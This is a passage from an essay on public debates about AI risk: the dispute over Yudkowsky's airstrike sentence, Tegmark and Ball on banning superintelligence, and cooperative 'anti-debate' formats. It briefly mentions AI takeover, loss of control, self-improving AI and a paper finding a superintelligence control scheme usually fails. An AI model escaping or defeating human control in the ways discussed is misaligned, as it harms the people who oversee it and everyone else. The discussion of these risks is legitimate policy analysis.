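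Shapira and his producer spent about half an hour of their 8 May stream on the reaction to the debate. Doom Debates lists chapters on why Yudkowsky wore steampunk, on a YouTube comment that read "Five Minutes In, Already Unhinged", and on "Liron's Jerry Springer Moment", a reference to the talk show known for its on-air fights. Another chapter is titled "Yud Wants Round 2", which suggests that Yudkowsky did not regret taking part.

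### The TIME article and the attack on Altman's house

47F's demand that Yudkowsky disavow violence came out of an argument that began in 2023. On 29 March that year, TIME published an article in which Yudkowsky called for an end to large AI training runs everywhere. He proposed international agreements, a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and tracking of all sales of GPUs, the chips used for training. If a country outside the agreement built a large GPU cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike". Andreessen and others said at the time that this was a call for violence.

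The accusation returned in April 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco while his family was inside. The next day there was a shooting at or near the house. The person who threw the Molotov cocktail had apparently joined the chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, and posted a couple of dozen messages. According to Shapira, nobody on the server had agreed with them, but Andreessen and others treated the link as confirmation. Yudkowsky does not belong to PauseAI.

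Shapira condemned the attack and asked on X for someone to argue that people like him had called for violence. John Alioto, an AI engineer who has worked with Microsoft and Google, accepted. In the resulting episode, *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira defended the article by comparing it to any proposal for an enforced law. He argued that countries would agree on a rule, most would keep it, and force would be used only if someone broke it and refused to stop. He considered it misleading to label the whole proposal a call for violence because one possible outcome is violence.

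Alioto objected to this defence because the passage Shapira had just read aloud mentions a country outside the agreement, so the airstrike could fall on a state that had never accepted the rule. He asked whether the signatories would bomb Paris if France did not sign. He exaggerated when he imagined a strike on a data centre that was only streaming video games, since the article was about large training runs. But he was right about the text, and his point matters because treaties normally bind only the states that join them. Shapira said he was sympathetic. He thought a strike on a third country could be excessive if only the United States and China agreed, and that Yudkowsky should have made clear that many countries needed to sign.

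They spent much longer on the meaning of "violent rhetoric". Alioto thought that lawful or justified violence was still violence, and gave the same answer when Shapira asked about guards who shoot intruders to protect infrastructure. Shapira said that the article counted if every proposal for a forcibly enforced law did, but called this a "pathological" way to use words. By then they agreed on nearly everything else. Alioto said that Yudkowsky had not called for lawless violence and bore no responsibility for the attacks.

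Alioto's better argument was that AI safety advocates can trace a path from today's chatbots to the end of the world, yet claim not to see how talk of airstrikes might lead someone to throw a firebomb. The comparison has some force, and an advocate can accept it without accepting blame. Almost any warning about a grave danger could prompt somebody to violence, including warnings about abortion, climate change or nuclear war, so the risk is a reason to choose words carefully and condemn attacks quickly rather than to stop giving warnings. Alioto himself cited Carl Sagan, the astronomer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, as someone who warned people without violent language. He thought Yudkowsky should have kept talk of airstrikes for private meetings with presidents.

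### Answering the charge or spreading it

Whether to reply to a charge depends largely on whether people would hear it anyway. They would have heard this one, because Andreessen has a large following and had been repeating it for three years, and an attack on a famous executive was bound to revive it. Schmid and Betsch's results favour replying in such a case.

But Shapira also gave the accusation some publicity it would not otherwise have had. He asked for someone to make it, and the title of the Alioto episode is a question about whether Yudkowsky called for violence, with the last word in capitals. Many more people see a title than listen for an hour, and those who see only the title don't hear the answer. In April, Shapira held a similar debate with Steven Balik, who calls Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist". He told his viewers on 1 May that people had criticised some of the debates about violence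 as low-quality. Three days later he was due to record another hour in which the subject came up again.

The format and the opponent greatly affected what listeners got from these events. Alioto began by saying that he had come to understand Shapira's view, accepted the disavowal, and eventually identified a real gap in a famous paragraph. In one chapter of the Balik episode, Shapira passes an "ideological Turing test" by stating his opponent's view well enough for the opponent to accept it. The next chapter covers their common ground. 47F got the disavowal he asked for, then changed his accusation to one about what a stranger might do in the future, which no disavowal can refute.

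An advocate can answer the charge of supporting violence by denying it, and anyone can now quote Yudkowsky's denials from video. The charge about the TIME article needs more care because the answer is not a simple no. In his notes to the Alioto episode, Shapira says that he does not call for lawless violence but accepts force as a last resort against those who egregiously violate an established government policy. A critic can easily quote only the second half of that position, so it is a poor subject for quick replies on X and a worse one for an hour-long debate with somebody who shouts.

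Advocates can do much of this in writing, without an opponent. They can publish a short condemnation of any attack and a corrected version of the airstrike sentence that specifies who must sign, who decides on enforcement and what steps come before force. Alioto's objections would be a good guide to what the new sentence has to cover. However, it took a live conversation to bring out Shapira's concession about countries that never signed.

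## Debates with policy experts and cooperative formats

Half a year before Yudkowsky's paid debate, Max Tegmark debated Dean Ball, a publicly named opponent who had been a senior adviser on technology policy in the Trump White House. Persuasion, an online magazine, describes Ball as the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, the administration's main statement of AI policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later met Ball in a format that required them to work together for part of the time.

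### Tegmark and Ball on banning superintelligence

Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, released on 21 November 2025, runs for about an hour and three-quarters. The motion was to ban developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. Shapira, the moderator, took the wording from a statement that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had published a month earlier and Ball had criticised on X.

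Ball first argued that "superintelligence" would be hard to define in a statute. He expected that by about 2030 AI systems would have largely solved mathematics and would be better than anybody at coding and legal reasoning. He did not think these systems would be dangerous in the way Tegmark feared, but he thought a law against superintelligence would probably ban them too. He added that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one, and that under a ban only an approved group could do that, which would give it a monopoly.

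Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. He wanted AI companies to be regulated like US drug makers, which must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell a drug. A company would have to convince independent experts that its system would not, for example, help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government.

Within 15 minutes, the debate had moved from a ban to licensing. Ball noticed at once, and in his closing statement he complained that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban. Tegmark said the statement was vague on purpose. He compared it to laws against child pornography, where broad agreement came first and lawyers settled the definitions afterwards. That is a sensible way to start a campaign, but it is awkward for a debate motion, because listeners who came to judge a ban mostly heard about licensing.

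Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness. He said it had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The usual estimate is about 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in America, because an FDA reviewer refused to approve the drug. Ball did not challenge the figure. The real history would have supported Tegmark's argument better, since a regulator stopped a harmful product before it went on sale.

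Ball's best objection was political. Aviation regulators ask manufacturers to show that particular parts meet particular standards, not that a plane will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write such standards for a system that can do almost anything. He argued that the regulator would need very wide powers, and that people whose jobs or businesses AI threatened would press it to block useful systems. Tegmark accepted that this could happen and offered to start with a single requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government.

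### What each conceded

Ball conceded the most on liability. He thinks Americans should usually release a technology, let the courts deal with any harm, and turn the experience into standards later. Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball agreed that liability is no help in that case, and that even bankrupting OpenAI would not cover the damage from a pandemic someone had made with its model. He did not dispute that risks of this size are a classic reason for public policy. But he preferred controls at physical chokepoints, such as requiring synthetic DNA companies to screen orders for pathogens, a policy he had worked on in government.

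He also said he would not be especially worried by a law under which the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He would not support it, and he expected the justices to decide unanimously each time that the model was unlikely to do so. He was open to asking laboratories for guarantees about how they test their models, depending on the details, and he wanted to reform the FDA rather than close it.

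Tegmark agreed that learning from mistakes had worked for cars and fire, and that it still suits most AI, including self-driving cars and programs that predict protein shapes. He wanted approval in advance only where even one mistake would be unacceptable. He also admitted that the people who signed his statement had very different reasons. Some feared losing control of AI, others feared for workers, and some religious leaders thought AI harmed human dignity.

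Verdon had taken at least ten minutes to concede that some technology might deserve a ban. Ball answered harder questions in a minute or two, and an advocate can quote his answers to other officials.

### Whether the probability of doom was the crux

Ball put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if the United States continued without regulation. Shapira concluded that their policies followed from these estimates, and that if they agreed on a figure of 25 or 40 per cent, they would propose much the same laws.

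A rough calculation mostly supports him. Ball feared tyranny, which he thought licensing would make substantially more likely. Suppose a licensing law removes a fraction *f* of a risk *p* of catastrophe, adds *d* to the chance of tyranny, and catastrophe is *k* times as bad as tyranny. The law is worth having if *fkp* is greater than *d*. If *f* is one half and *k* is 10, Ball's estimate of *p* makes *fkp* 0.05 per cent, so he should reject the law if it makes tyranny a tenth of a percentage point more likely. If *p* is 25 per cent, *fkp* is above 100 per cent, and the law is worth having whatever it does to the chance of tyranny.

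But Ball also thought licensing might well make AI less safe. He argued that the FDA had locked in an old assumption that a disease is the same in everyone, which now holds back personalised treatments, and that an AI regulator could lock in equally bad assumptions. If he is right, *f* is zero or negative, and no estimate of the probability of doom should make him support the law. Whether licensing works is therefore a second crux, which Shapira's summary left out. That question is easier to study than the probability of doom, since other industries have had licences for decades.

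Neither man examined the other's number closely. Ball chose his mainly because he did not think any of the large laboratories would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide had not known what it would do either. He based his own number partly on a paper he wrote with three graduate students. They calculated that a popular scheme for controlling superintelligence would fail 92 per cent of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. That result covers only one scheme, and Ball could have asked about the others.

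They also disagreed about whether AI that improves itself would run out of control. Ball pointed out that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, without disaster. Tegmark answered that humans had been part of each of those processes and set their pace. He compared self-improvement without humans to a nuclear explosion, in which each splitting atom causes more to split.

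Shapira held no vote, so the debate shows only what the two men would accept under questioning. It reached people beyond his usual viewers because The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* re-released it for Nathan Labenz's listeners.

### Why advocates who ignore e/acc might debate Ball

Ball is an accelerationist in the broad sense that he argues against slowing AI down, but he is not e/acc and does not argue from thermodynamics. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent. Ball doubts that it would be godlike, but he calls the use of AI in bioweapon research "a real threat model, obviously". He also worries about AI companies becoming more powerful than the institutions meant to check them. He opposed California's SB 1047 but supported SB 53, a later state AI safety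 bill.

The forum member who advised ignoring e/acc did so because of its bad arguments, motivated reasoning and lack of power, but none of these reasons fits Ball. The legitimation argument hardly applies either, because Ball has drafted White House policy and does not need Tegmark to make him respectable. He could even become an ally. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that people who fear AI doom are more at home on the political right than on the left.

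Not all advocates like Ball. The safety campaigner Holly Elmore spends about 20 minutes of a Doom Debates episode on what Shapira's chapter list calls her "beef" with him. She also criticizes Yudkowsky in the next chapter.

### Accelerationists in Washington

In 2025 people with accelerationist views gained a great deal of power over American AI policy, largely by taking government jobs. President Trump put David Sacks, a venture capitalist, in charge of AI policy at the White House. Ball joined the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the administration published the Action Plan in July. It also changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Ball thinks the new name better describes an organisation meant to write technical standards.

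The Action Plan does not mention superintelligence. Tegmark praised the omission because he thought it showed how much the country could gain from AI tools without superintelligence. Ball said the word was left out because the plan's many contributors could not agree on what it meant. Readers therefore could not learn from the plan that Ball, its main drafter, put the chance of doom at about one in 10,000. The public knows this because Shapira asked him in a debate. Getting such estimates on the record is a strong reason to debate current and former officials, whose estimates can affect the law.

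E/acc may have had little to do with this. Tegmark said the main argument against regulation in Washington is that China will get there first, and that argument doesn't depend on Verdon's physics. Accelerationists also don't always get what they want, as 404 Media's headline about a "decel president" suggests. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, clashed with Anthropic over the company's restrictions on the use of its AI. That quarrel was about who decides how the military uses a model, so it is weak evidence of whether officials want faster development.

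The claim that e/acc lacks power may therefore still be true of Verdon, but it is plainly false of accelerationists in general. An advocate who wants to affect policy would do better to prepare answers about China and regulatory capture than about entropy. Accelerationists' influence does not by itself make public debate the best way to deliver those answers, since officials also read memos and take meetings, and some will speak more frankly without a camera.

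### Verdon against Vitalik Buterin

Verdon also went on to debate Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, on 25 March 2026 in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). Buterin argues for "d/acc" (defensive or decentralised acceleration), which means developing technology quickly but taking more care to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. He has told Shapira that his probability of doom is between 8 and 12 per cent. That makes him safety-minded, though his views are much closer to Verdon's than Leahy's or Yudkowsky's are.

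The conversation lasted 98 minutes. According to the chapter list from a16z crypto, about 21 minutes were spent on thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation, 18 on open source and local AI, and 8 on whether to slow AI down. Listeners again had to wait to hear about the danger, this time for 54 minutes.

The venue was also friendly to Verdon. Andreessen's investment firm owns the show, and one of the two hosts, Eddy Lazzarin, has recorded another episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause". The firm republished the debate in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (a16z, 2026).

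Verdon has publicly debated Shapira, Leahy and Buterin, so it would be unfair to accuse him of avoiding debate. Sam Altman never answered Shapira's invitation, but the heads of large companies ignore most invitations, and Altman does not call himself an accelerationist.

### The anti-debate

Liv Boeree, a poker champion who hosts a podcast about competition and cooperation, tried a different format with Ball and Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024 because he lost hope that the company would handle human-level AI responsibly. In an "anti-debate" released on her podcast, *Win-Win with Liv Boeree*, on 1 April 2026, Ball and Kokotajlo discussed whether governments should regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market and technology executives. Stephanie Lepp, a media producer, designed the format, which starts as an ordinary debate and then changes the speakers' tasks.

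| Step | What the speakers do | Minutes, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statements | Each argues for his own view | 13 |
| Rebuttals | Each answers the other | 6 |
| Free debate | They argue without a set order | 11 |
| Steelmanning | Each states the other's view in its strongest form | 9 |
| Red-teaming | Each attacks his own case | 6 |
| Synthesis | They look together for a proposal both could accept | 26 |
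| Closing statements | Each sums up | 8 |

They spent about 30 minutes opposing each other and 41 minutes on the three cooperative steps. The LessWrong writer who watched Leahy and Verdon thought the two spent only five to ten minutes of their three hours finding exactly where they disagreed.

Boeree's *Anti-Debate* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the format's aim as a synthesis or a new solution to the problem of governing AI, but names no proposal that came out of it. Boeree called the format experimental and asked readers which speaker they found more compelling and how to improve it. A copy of the post shows a score of ten and no comments, so it provides no viewer reactions for judging the format.

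Any agreement would be hard to credit to the format, since two people who know each other's views and want to talk may do well in almost any format. Ball and Kokotajlo had already appeared together in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, before Ball went to the White House. Kokotajlo often picks expert opponents. In Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (June 2025), he argued with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan about whether AI is a normal technology, like electricity, or something closer to a new species.

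### What a cooperative format helps with

The anti-debate is a good answer to the complaint that debates reward aggression. A speaker who has to state his opponent's view fairly, with the opponent present, gains little from mockery. The format would also have saved time in Leahy's debate with Verdon. If Leahy had first had to state Verdon's view of growth, Verdon could have quickly corrected him.

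Nathan Young, who runs debates at conferences, thinks debaters cannot admit mistakes because they worry about how they look, as he writes in *Debate experiments*. Red-teaming also addresses this problem, because neither speaker loses face when both must criticise their own case.

Young has tried other ways to get the same result. At a conference called The Curve, he moderated a debate between Ball and Gabriel Weil, a law professor, and another between Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. Each speaker controlled the discussion for blocks of time. Young rated both debates "okay but not great". They took a long time to reach the important disagreements, and he recalls Ball and Weil saying that they had not really understood each other's position beforehand. Ball spent much of their debate on the defensive.

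At Young's best event, one respected person asked a panel whatever he wanted to know, and Young stopped anyone else from taking over. Young now thinks that a knowledgeable questioner who insists on answers matters more than the format, and he names Dwarkesh Patel, whose question had stumped Hotz, as a good example. He also suggests that debaters talk briefly beforehand to find out where they disagree. This would take little effort and could have helped Ball and Weil.

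### Legitimation and small audiences

Cooperative formats do not reduce the risk of legitimizing an opponent and may increase it. An advocate who spends nine minutes on the best version of an opponent's case lends it more respect than one who only attacks it. This does little harm when the opponent is Ball, but it would help an anonymous account that posts insults. Opponents could also clip the part where an advocate attacks his own case and post it on X as a confession, much as Verdon used Leahy's remark about force.

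The format also needs two willing people. 47F would not have spent six minutes criticising his own claims, and a producer cannot make an evasive speaker steelman the other side honestly. The accelerationists who would agree to an anti-debate are probably the ones who already argue fairly, while those who benefit most from shouting can decline.

A 90-minute conversation in which two men politely look for common ground is also unlikely to attract people who do not already care about AI policy, and Boeree announced it on a forum whose members mostly do. A policy debate may not need a large audience if it reaches a few hundred people who influence policy, including congressional staff and the officials who write the next plan. To reach the general public, an advocate would have to appear on shows people already follow, and their hosts usually want an adversarial debate.
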